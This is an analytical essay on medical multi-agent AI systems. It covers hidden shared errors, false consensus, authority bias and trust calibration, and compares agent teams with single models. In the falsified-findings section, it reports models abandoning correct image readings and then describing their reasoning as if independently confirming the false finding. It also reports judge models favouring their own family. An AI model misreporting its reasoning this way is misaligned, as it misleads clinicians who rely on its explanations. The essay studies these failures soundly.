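Suppose a developer could explain every component perfectly. In the run where the record reader omits the asthma, the drug checker approves adenosine because the summary describes a fast rhythm and nothing that rules the drug out. The synthesiser recommends adenosine because the guideline supports it and the checker approved it. Both explanations are accurate, but neither mentions asthma because the word isn't in either component's input. Input attribution can score a missing word only if the baseline contains it, and the developer would need to suspect the omission already to choose such a baseline.

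The scores can't be multiplied across components either. If the summary accounts for half of the checker's output, and the checker's message for half of the synthesiser's, it doesn't follow that the summary accounts for a quarter of the recommendation. Each score is measured against its own baseline, perhaps a blank summary in one case and a different warning in the other. The summary also reaches the synthesiser directly. And the agents pass each other words chosen partly at random, so a small change inside the checker may leave its message unchanged or turn "safe" into "unsafe". Replaying the whole system avoids these problems by measuring the effect of a change on the final recommendation, without examining the inside of any component.

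Many hospitals couldn't use these methods anyway, because they use a closed model over a network and can only send text and get text back. Integrated gradients needs the model's derivatives, while attribution graphs, probes and translators need its internal activity. Attribution graphs also require training an imitation network, which takes considerable computing power. None of these methods can be used on CardioAgent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, or on the o3 model that Yan and colleagues tested. Cui and colleagues' radiotherapy system uses an open Llama model, so its developers could try them.

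With a closed model, a hospital can still delete or change parts of the input and rerun the model, which also lets it estimate Shapley values. It can give the stored trace to an open model acting as a judge, and probe that open model. Only the provider can examine the activity inside the closed model, so a hospital investigating an injury would have to ask the provider what happened there and could not check the reply.

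## When agreement between agents is evidence

The first half of the fourth premise is that agreement between components confirms an answer. Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents could easily have made the same mistake.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right on 32.8% of questions (0.8⁵) and all five are wrong on 0.03% (0.2⁵), so a unanimous answer is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the five are instead copies of one model and always give the same answer, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time. A doctor can't tell from a 5–0 vote alone which kind of panel produced it.

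Real panels fall between these extremes. To find out where, researchers mark each agent's answer to every test question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, calculate the correlation between each pair of agents, and take the average, ρ. A value of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a value of 1 means that the agents fail on exactly the same questions. The effective number of judges is then:

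n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Five agents with an average correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent agents (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6)). Fifty such agents would count as 1.64, and adding more could never raise the count above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary by chance as much as this panel's. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

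### How much real judges overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

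When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Their agreement was still informative, because the same figures imply that the majority was right only about 63% of the time when the models disagreed. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

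Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses. The table shows their results on 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority vote right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
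| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number was the most accurate, so a designer shouldn't add weak models just to raise that number. On a second set of pairs, however, where the strong models had less of an advantage, all eleven models together did best. Using strong models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. Pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

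Shared errors also weaken components that check other components. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models acting as judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and rate models from their own provider or family especially favorably. If the drug checker in the asthma system runs on the same model as the diagnosing agent, it may approve the mistakes it should catch.

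None of these tasks was medical, and the judges worked separately. Agents on a medical panel often run on the same model and read each other's answers, so their errors may well overlap more than the judges' did.

### An audit of medical panels

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how medical agents reach agreement. They first posted their audit, MedAgentAudit, in October 2025 and have since revised it. It had three stages:

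1. They collected 3,600 logs from six multi-agent designs. GPT-5.2 looked for failures in 720 of the logs, and two clinical experts sorted its findings into ten types. Two experts then read 360 more logs without finding a new type.
2. They ran the six designs on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about medical images. With four language models for each kind of question, this made 14,400 cases. Within a run, every agent used the same model.
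3. An auditor, built on Gemini 3 Flash, read the messages at fixed points in each run and judged whether a particular failure had occurred. It did not intervene.

| Stage of the run | Failure | Share of audited cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the case | Unsupported or false observation | 16.63% |
| | Ignoring the image or the question | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Specialist role unsuited to the task | 22.71% |
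| | Specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% |
| | Repeating initial views | 98.42% |
| | Leaving a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
| Decision | Rejecting a correct minority | 5.11% |
| | Authority bias | 28.76% |
| | Ignoring contradictory reasons | 5.48% |
| | Changing the answer between rounds without new grounds | 18.53% |

The shares have different denominators, since some designs lack some of the steps.

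Authority bias here means accepting a claim because of who made it, or because it is long and full of jargon, without checking it against the case. In one run, two specialist agents kept answer A after re-examining a pelvic CT scan, but the synthesising agent chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. All three specialists were the same model with different instructions. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, a test of multidisciplinary second opinions, warn against treating such labels as validated expertise.

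Authority bias at the step where one agent synthesises the discussion rose from 35.30% in the first round to 68.75% in the third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias strengthens over successive rounds. But most of these designs stop once the agents agree, so only the disputed cases reach a third round. Some of the rise could come from this selection, even if no synthesiser became more deferential during a run.

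The 5.11% rate for rejected minorities is probably less reassuring than it sounds. This failure can occur only when a minority of agents is right, but the denominator also includes all the cases in which the agents agreed or the majority was right. A doctor would want to know how often a correct minority is rejected, as a share of the cases in which a minority is correct, and the overall rate doesn't measure that.

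#### Checking the auditor against physicians

For each type of failure, Zhu and colleagues drew 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had passed. Three clinical experts judged each of the 400 steps without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority decided. The experts confirmed 152 of the 200 flags. Among the 200 steps the auditor had passed, they found six failures.

So roughly a quarter of the flags were false alarms, and the share was higher for some failures. The experts confirmed 13 of the 20 flags for authority bias. If that proportion held throughout, the 28.76% would fall to about 19%, though this is a rough correction from 20 examples of single steps. The experts also confirmed 13 flags for unsupported observations, but the auditor had missed two of 20, so the true rate could be above or below the reported rate.

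The auditor also ran on the same model as a quarter of the systems it audited, so it may have missed some of the same errors they did.

#### What near-universal repetition means

The experts confirmed 17 of the 20 flags for repetition, so false alarms don't explain why 98.42% of cases were flagged for it. The figure is high partly because a case counts if any agent repeats itself or others at any audited step, and most cases have several such steps. The rate for single steps was 86.89%. If each case had three independent steps at that rate, 99.8% of cases would contain at least one repetition.

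The definition is also strict, because an agent fails if it agrees without pointing to new evidence, correcting something or explicitly checking a finding. A consultant who reread the notes and said only "I agree" would also fail.

The finding shows that later rounds seldom add evidence that a reader can see. If five agents agree in the first round and again in the third, the second agreement shouldn't count as another five opinions. Repetition doesn't show that the agents were wrong, or that none of them looked at the case again. A doctor also couldn't use it to pick out bad runs, since nearly every run contains it.

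These were multiple-choice questions, and none of the six designs used retrieval or tools. Systems that look up guidelines between rounds may add more.

### How one error becomes several confirmations

In one of the audited runs, an agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct option, A, but described the specimen label as a surgical clamp and the scene as an operation. Other agents built on that description, and the panel eventually chose B unanimously. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the general process, in which an unsupported claim enters other agents' prompts, they treat it as evidence and repeat it, and each repetition makes it look better supported.

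Agents can also confirm an error without communicating, if they depend on the same faulty input. When the record reader leaves the patient's asthma out of its summary, the drug checker and the diagnosing agent both rely on that summary, and the synthesiser receives two outputs that agree on adenosine.

As an invented example, suppose the record reader omits something vital in 2% of cases, and three later agents that depend on its summary then all give the wrong answer. In the other 98%, each of the three errs 5% of the time, independently. Each agent is therefore wrong in 6.9% of cases overall. If all their errors were independent, the three would be wrong together in 0.03% of cases (0.069³). Because they share the summary, they are all wrong in 2.01%, about 60 times as often.

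An average correlation can hide a rare problem that makes every agent fail at once, so the effective number of judges in this example, 1.9 out of 3, doesn't look alarming. In medicine, that rare failure may be the one that harms someone. Running the three agents on different models wouldn't help, because the omission is in the text they all receive.

### False findings from a tool or a radiologist

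An agent may also agree with a false claim after reaching the right answer on its own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested this in a small pilot in August 2026. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. The researchers then gave them a finding that contradicted the correct answer, either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to an unnamed radiologist, and asked again.

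The table shows how often each model gave up an answer that had been right.

| Model | Right at first | Gave it up after the tool's finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

This comparison doesn't establish that the models defer to people more than to machines, because the source of the false finding and the way it was delivered changed together. The tool's finding was structured data that the model saw only if it called the tool, while the radiologist's was ordinary prose that always appeared in the conversation. Sonnet 5 never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases, and those counted as resistance. It gave up its answer in three (37.5%) of the eight cases in which it saw the false finding.

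Roy and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by delivering a machine's finding as prose and a radiologist's finding through a tool. They ran fewer than the 251 cases they had planned, so the percentages are rough.

In 16 of 18 cases, Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false, which suggests that it mostly ignored the tool. Its resistance to the tool therefore wasn't necessarily good judgement, since a correct warning might have had as little effect.

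The models' explanations did not show that they had abandoned their first answers. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape. After the false claim, it reported that the shape was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who read only the second message would think two readers had examined the image and seen the same thing. In almost every group of abandoned answers, no explanation mentioned a conflict with the claim.

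Telling the models to check automated findings against the image lowered the rate for three of them, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, but the sample was too small for the result to be reliable.

### Whether design can restore independence

Designers can reply that these are faults of particular panels. If agents run on different models, work from separate evidence and keep their disagreements visible, their agreement should be a stronger sign that they are right.

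#### Different models

The best medical evidence for this reply comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* They had three doctor agents discuss cases under a supervisor, and compared teams built on one model with a team that combined o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On rare diseases, the mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best single-model team, and included it in the top ten in 61.4%, compared with 57.1%. Three copies of Gemini in discussion ranked the right diagnosis first slightly less often than Gemini alone, so each copy apparently added little useful information that the others lacked.

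On 165 complex case reports, however, the mixed team led by only one case (60 right compared with 59). It also missed some diagnoses that the best single model or single-model team had found. Yuan and colleagues call one cause the "consensus trap", in which two agents that share a wrong answer gradually lead a third to abandon the right one.

These results show that different models can contribute different ideas, which is valuable in a list of possible diagnoses. They don't show that agreement within a mixed team is more trustworthy, because that would require comparing the team's accuracy when its agents agreed at the outset with its accuracy when they didn't. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the strong models shared many errors even though they came from different companies, which is a reason for doubt.

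Zhu and colleagues' audit can't settle the matter because it included no teams that mixed different models. One of the six designs it tested, ReConcile, was originally meant for diverse models, so the audit may not be a fair test of it.

#### Separate evidence

In the asthma system, the drug checker could read the pharmacy's dispensing record instead of the summary. If the record reader omitted the asthma, the checker would still find the inhalers and could flag the problem. Agreement between the two would then be stronger evidence, because the same omission would have to occur in two places to mislead both.

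Neither medical study tested giving agents different information, because all the agents worked from the same case description. An agent that sees only the dispensing record knows less about the patient and may raise more false alarms. Gong and colleagues found that letting agents answer before they see one another's opinions isn't enough to make their agreement evidence.

#### Preserved dissent

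A panel can also keep the minority's reasons after the vote. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, an agent in the role of attending physician reads the reasons on both sides when specialists disagree. The paper presents cases in which most specialists rejected a correct diagnosis and this agent recovered it from the minority's arguments. These cases don't show how often the agent overturns a majority that was right. An arbitrator can also be influenced by a specialist's title.

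Combining agents' opinions may be useful even when their agreement is weak evidence. In Bokov and colleagues' test, reports synthesised from several specialists' opinions scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five shared criteria, including factual grounding. The scores came from a language model that the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings. The synthesised reports also used more model calls, so the discussion may not have caused the improvement. The researchers themselves reject consensus as a substitute for measuring quality.

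Preserving dissent also requires keeping the agents' first votes. In the debate experiments described earlier, a single round made nearly all the panels unanimous. A doctor who sees only the final vote can't tell whether the panel agreed from the start or began split 3–2.

A hospital that stores the first votes can measure how well agreement within its own panel predicts a correct answer. On past cases with known answers, it can compare how often the panel was right when those votes were unanimous and when they were split. It will need many cases, because a panel that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten errors in 200 cases, and fewer still will be unanimous.

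## Modular systems compared with single models

The second half of the fourth premise is that dividing a system reduces neither accuracy nor clarity. Designers usually support this by showing that their agents outperform a single model, but the single model often had fewer resources.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

If the asthma system picks the right drug in more test cases than a single language model does, its agents may be running on a better model. They also make several model calls per case instead of one, and they search guidelines and use a drug database that the single model can't access. Any of these differences could explain the result. A fair test gives both sides the same base model, tools and information, and about the same amount of computation.

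Computation is the hardest factor to match when comparing a panel with a single model, because the single model can use extra computation in different ways. It can reason for longer, or it can answer the question several times independently and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Self-consistency is the natural comparison for a panel because it also produces several answers, but without discussion.

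Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which five agents debated. These are the average results over 14 combinations of model and test:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One answer from one model | 67.0% |
| Most common of five separate answers | 74.7% |
| Five agents after a debate | 71.5% |

The five separate answers were the agents' first answers, given before they read one another's. A vote on these would have scored almost 8 points higher than a single answer, while the debate scored 4.5 points higher, so the discussion itself lowered the score by about 3 points.

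Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison can match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers and the number of tool calls. No experiment can equalise all six, so *PACE* proposes a one-sided rule. Researchers can claim that a multi-agent system is better only if the single model they compare it with used at least as much of whatever they chose to match. They can claim that the system has no advantage if a single model did as well without using more.

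### Results at equal computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies of general tasks. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included repeated sampling, but in 53 of those they did not beat the repeated samples. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched resource, teams were 4.2 percentage points behind on average. Where researchers explicitly matched a resource, the gap was 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the averages don't represent the whole literature. In the one study that plotted accuracy against cost, teams were 2 points ahead.

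*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams in three model families, giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agents did as well as the teams or better on questions that require several linked facts. The paper attributes this to the messages between agents, each of which is a bottleneck where information can be lost. The record reader's omission of the patient's asthma is a loss of this kind.

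*PACE* also includes a new experiment with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The cost of a debate grows faster than the number of agents, because they read one another's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With r = 0.2, five agents and three rounds use as many tokens as 23 separate answers. The measured figure was about 22.

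On 250 exam questions, the debate was right 56.7% of the time, while a vote over 16 separate answers was right 58.1% of the time and used fewer tokens. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the debate is unlikely to have an advantage of more than 3.5 percentage points. All five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

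In another task, the researcher divided the evidence among five agents. Each saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and only two of the six that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, which is worse than guessing among the four. The same model with all the facts in one prompt was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

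This is an artificial task for a small model, but it measures the loss from making a system traceable by showing the final agent only the specialists' messages. When every agent sees everything, the messages add no new information, although the extra computation may still help.

Discussion can also harm good agents while helping poor ones. Suppose each round turns a wrong agent right with probability a, and a right agent wrong with probability b, regardless of how many others are right. If the agents start with accuracy p, one round changes it by

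(1 − p) × a − p × b

The change is negative whenever p is above a ÷ (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%.

### Accuracy in medical tests

Wu and colleagues compared their headache system with single models on 90 published cases. The task was to identify which of seven red flags each patient had. They used either a short question or a longer prompt with definitions and decision rules from clinical guidelines. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported flags that were correct with the share of real flags that were reported. A perfect score is 1.

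| Model | Single, short question | Single, guideline text | Team, short question | Team, guideline text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 30B | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Dividing the work among agents lowered scores for four of the five models with the short question, but raised them for all five with the guideline text. However, all five single models did worse with the guideline text than without it, perhaps because they had to apply the rules for seven flags at once. When the team of agents and the single model each use their better prompt, the team scores 0.035 to 0.094 higher on four models and slightly lower on Llama, despite the paper's claim that the team with guidelines consistently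 scored highest.

The study did not test a single model that answers seven separate questions, each with only the relevant guideline text. If that model did as well as the modular system, the benefit would come from asking one thing at a time, and an orchestrator would not be needed.

The researchers acknowledge that even the best score, 0.605, is too low for clinical use. On average, 40% of the flags the system reported for a patient were wrong, and it missed 20% of the real ones. The researchers also call the system more transparent than a single model, but they didn't ask any clinicians to compare the two.

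*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included a more useful control. Four models revised the treatment of patients whose conditions or drugs conflicted. Each model worked in three ways: it answered directly, it listed the clinical goals and conflicts before answering, or it listed them and then convened specialist agents to resolve the conflicts.

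One patient was taking warfarin and had received an antibiotic that interacts with it. Models that answered directly kept the antibiotic, while those that first listed the goals and conflicts replaced it, with or without specialist agents, so the improvement came from the extra steps. The researchers conclude that a single agent with those steps can do as well as a team. However, there were only four patients, and the team sometimes helped. For a patient who needed surgery soon after receiving a heart stent, Mistral's team covered 5.5 of the 6 recommended actions, while Mistral alone covered 3.

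Four clinicians rated the therapy team's explanations between 3.3 and 5 out of 5. They didn't rate the single agent's explanations, so the study can't show which system's were clearer. Mistral's explanation scored 3.3 when it listed goals and treatments without reasons, and 5 when it organised the plan into before, during and after surgery. Any single model could also produce either format.

Bokov and colleagues argue that earlier medical studies show that teams of agents are feasible, but not that interaction between agents causes the gains, because a team usually also involves more model calls, longer inputs, different prompts and sometimes retrieval. They acknowledge that their own study has the same limitation. The synthesised reports that outscored the main specialist's opinion used an average of about 133,000 tokens per case, and the study included no single-model alternative with the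 same number of tokens.

More discussion was not associated with better reports in that study. The mean score was 2.53 out of 3 after one round, 2.42 after two and 2.44 after three or more, although the cases were about equally complex. Some of this difference is due to the models, since the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually agreed in the first round. But the difference is also consistent with Zhu and colleagues' audit of medical panels, which found near-universal repetition.

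Designers can avoid much of this computation by using several agents only when a single agent is uncertain. *Learning When to Collaborate* (Hou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to questions about medical images. Its system used 72% fewer tokens and remained competitive with existing multi-agent systems.

### Vivaldi

The most detailed comparison of explanations comes from Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series*. Their system, Vivaldi, interprets the vital signs of emergency patients and has five agents under an orchestrator:

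- The triage agent uses ordinary code to calculate safety scores from the vital signs. A language model then adjusts the warning limits to the patient's history, such as long-standing high blood pressure.
- The doctor forms hypotheses and requests further calculations.
- The consultant criticises the doctor's analysis and suggests alternatives.
- The coder writes and runs Python programs, and returns numbers and charts.
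- The synthesiser writes the final explanation. It must keep the doctor's decisions unless they are obviously inconsistent.

The doctor, consultant and coder agents worked for up to three rounds, and the doctor agent could stop sooner. For comparison, the same language model received the patient's data in one prompt and had to produce the whole assessment without tools or intermediate steps.

Six clinicians, mostly from emergency and internal medicine, gave 109 reviews. Among other things, they judged whether the evidence justified the conclusions and whether the explanation was relevant to the patient. "Yes" counted as 100, "partially" as 50 and "no" as 0.

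| Model | Justification, single | Justification, team | Relevance, single | Relevance, team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 81.8 | 94.4 | 77.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92.3 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 85.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.9 | 96.2 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.0 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 85.0 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 96.2 |

Gabrielli and colleagues class Gemini and Claude as "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. For these two together, relevance fell by 14.5 points and justification by 9.9. For the other three, which include the medically trained MedGemma, relevance rose by 9.7 points and justification by 6.9 according to the abstract, or by 10.4 and 7.3 according to the paper's table. Putting GPT 5.2 in this second group is odd, because OpenAI also offers it as a reasoning model.

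The researchers suggest that strong models already work through the steps internally, so the extra structure distracts them from what matters most. That would fit the threshold calculation above, but the pilot is too small to confirm it. Judging from the percentages, each model received only 7 to 13 reviews in each set-up, so changing one review from "yes" to "no" would move a score by 8 to 14 points. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 29 points for the fall in relevance, and −2 to 16 for the gain in justification. The real uncertainty is greater, because these intervals treat the reviews as independent even though the same six people wrote all of them.

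#### Calculations in code

The benefit of calculating in code is much clearer. Mean arterial pressure, for example, is the systolic pressure plus twice the diastolic, divided by three. For the asthma patient, whose pressure is 104/70, that gives 81. The single models' estimates of mean arterial pressure were off by about 10 to 12 on average, while the code was always right. On qSOFA, a three-item score for the danger of serious infection, using code raised F1 from 48 to 100 for the non-thinking models and from 64 to 100 for the thinking ones.

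Some of the improvement came from the agents rather than from code. The agents graded each patient's urgency on a five-level scale, and the F1 for that task rose from 40.7 to 65.4 among the non-thinking models and from 61.0 to 64.6 among the thinking ones. The single models recognised none of the most urgent patients, while the teams recognised 30% of them. However, estimates of pain and length of stay got worse in three of four comparisons.

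The single models had no calculator, so these results don't show that five roles are better than one model with the same code. The five-role system also used 13 to 38 times as many tokens as the single models and took 5 to 14 times as long. With GPT 5.2, it took an average of 478 seconds (about eight minutes) per patient, which may be too long when a patient's pulse is 194. Part of the delay came from the coder repeatedly writing ≤, which Python rejects, and having to try again.

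*CardioAgent* has a similar limitation. The same model scored 55.6% on nine synthetic cases with a general prompt, 66.7% with a cardiology prompt and 100% as a full agent. But the full agent gained tools, patient records and guideline search all at once. Its biggest improvement came on a question about kidney function, where a tool did the calculation.

### Whether a team's reasons are more accurate

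A well-organised explanation can still contain false statements, so in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) scored the stated reasons as well as the answers. They compared a single model with three multi-agent designs: a panel with a moderator, a debate, and a hierarchy in which agents revise earlier agents' proposals. They tested each design with four models on three tasks, giving 36 comparisons with a single model.

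Teams did better than single models on the task itself in 23 of the 36 comparisons. A language model scored the explanations by splitting each into single claims and checking them against the patient's notes or medical references. The share of claims with problems clearly changed in 12 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models.

The team had more computation than the single model in every comparison, so a lack of computation can't explain the eight increases. The scores count any claim that the references neither support nor refute as a fabrication, though some of those claims may be true.

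A further experiment suggests that the final agent strongly affects a team's explanation, so someone who reads only that explanation is judging the final agent as much as the team. In the hierarchy built on Qwen3-32B, Jang and colleagues kept all the earlier messages and replaced only the final agent with GPT-5.4-mini. On exam questions, claims that contradicted the references fell from 9.3% to 4.3%, and claims that the references couldn't settle fell from 16.7% to 11.2%.

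### A single system that shows its searches

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, which is hard to classify as either a modular system or a single model. It is one language model that chooses whether to reason, look up a disease, find similar patients, search the literature, or diagnose. The developers trained the whole sequence of actions together, rewarding correct diagnoses and searches that found useful evidence. No agents exchange messages, but the log contains every search and its results.

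Deep-DxSearch named the right common disease first in 42.2% of cases, compared with 24.0% for GPT-4o with access to the same documents. On an outside set of rare-disease cases, Deep-DxSearch scored 46.3% and a multi-agent system 45.1%, so using a single agent didn't put it at a disadvantage. Three physicians rated Deep-DxSearch's transparency 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning without a comparable trail of sources. Deep-DxSearch scored lower on time, with 2.0 compared with 4.0 for DeepSeek-R1, because the evidence takes a while to read.

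The system's searches affect its accuracy. When the researchers removed its document collections one at a time, removing the patient records lowered accuracy the most, by 5.5 points on common diseases and 4.1 on rare ones. When they added irrelevant documents to the search results, the system kept a 10% lead in accuracy over a version trained without rewards for its searches. But these are averages over many patients, and they don't show whether a particular diagnosis depended on the evidence in its log. The physicians judged more than 98% of the reasoning steps and disease lookups to be valid or helpful, which is evidence that the steps are plausible. However, training rewarded good searches, so part of what the model learned was to produce searches that look sensible.

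Deep-DxSearch and the single model that physicians assessed in Yan and colleagues' study are both traceable because they get their evidence through recorded tool calls. A designer who only wants a trail of sources therefore doesn't need several agents. Separate components help more with repairs, because a hospital can replace a faulty record reader without changing the drug checker, whereas retraining Deep-DxSearch to search better could also change how it diagnoses.

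### Modular and interpretable systems

A model is interpretable by design if a person can follow the whole calculation from input to output. One of CardioAgent's tools uses a model of this kind, the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure gets two points for her age, one for her blood pressure and one for being female, for a total of four. An explanation that lists these points gives the actual calculation, so it must be faithful. A doctor can check the sum by hand and can also object to the scoring rule.

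The case for interpretable models is that people don't have to guess how they work inside. Caruana and colleagues could find and correct the dangerous pneumonia rule because it was visible in their model. An explanation added later to an opaque model would have revealed the rule only if it were faithful to the model.

Dividing a system into agents makes it modular, but it doesn't make it interpretable, meaning that a person can understand how it works. The stroke score is interpretable without being modular. Wu and colleagues call their headache diagnoses "explicit and interpretable" because each specialist gives a yes or no with reasons. A reader can see which specialist gave each answer, but not how its language model reached it.

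Defenders of modular systems can answer that interpretable models need structured inputs. A stroke score can't take a page of notes as input, and no short list of points can account for everything in a complicated history. A modular system can use a language model to interpret the notes and a rule that people can check to make the decision. In the asthma case, the drug checker could be a table that flags adenosine for patients with asthma. Its warnings would be easy to explain, although the table would still depend on a language model to recognise asthma when the notes mention only "a blue inhaler, used most nights".

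## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

The fifth premise is that clinicians who can see a system's steps and sources will trust it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers test this in several ways, and the same doctors can score better on one measure and worse on another.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as giving the drug that the system recommends. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A doctor may trust the asthma system but not use it because the patient can't wait for the answer. Another may doubt the system but follow it anyway at night, with no colleague to ask.

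Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted their automated controllers and rejected them, which undermined the benefits of automation.

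### Average reliability and single cases

Suppose the asthma system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor expects it to be right 80% of the time. The doctor's trust is calibrated to the system's average reliability, but that may not help them identify the 20 wrong recommendations.

A doctor who can't pick them out and follows 80 recommendations at random will follow about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. If each case has two options and only one is right, the doctor also gets 4 cases right by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 68. Following every recommendation would have given 80. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formula for people who can't tell right advice from wrong:

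expected accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

Here a is the system's accuracy and f is the share of recommendations people follow. When a is above one half, people who can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones do best by following every recommendation. They can be more accurate than the system only if they learn to tell the two apart.

Lee and See have terms for these finer distinctions. Trust has good resolution if it differs clearly between levels of capability, and temporal specificity if it changes as the situation changes. It has functional specificity if it attaches to particular parts of a system. For example, a doctor might trust the drug checker more than the record reader, and reread the notes before accepting a recommendation. A modular system allows this kind of trust, provided the doctor can learn how reliable each component is.

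### What a questionnaire can't show

Many studies measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". The score alone can't show whether someone trusts the system too much or too little, because that also depends on how accurate the system is. A doctor who scores 6 out of 7 may have too much trust in a system that is right 60% of the time and too little in one that is right 99% of the time.

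Asking people whether their trust is calibrated doesn't show whether it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea, each about an AI system they chose. Those who trusted the system more also tended to say that their trust matched its performance. But people with too much trust would probably say the same, and Rehman states that the survey measured perceived calibration, with no independent evidence of how well the systems performed.

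It is better to ask doctors how likely each recommendation is to be right. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the recommendations they rate 90% likely to be right should turn out right. But a doctor who answers "80%" every time will look perfectly calibrated to the asthma system, which is right 80% of the time, without distinguishing any case from another.

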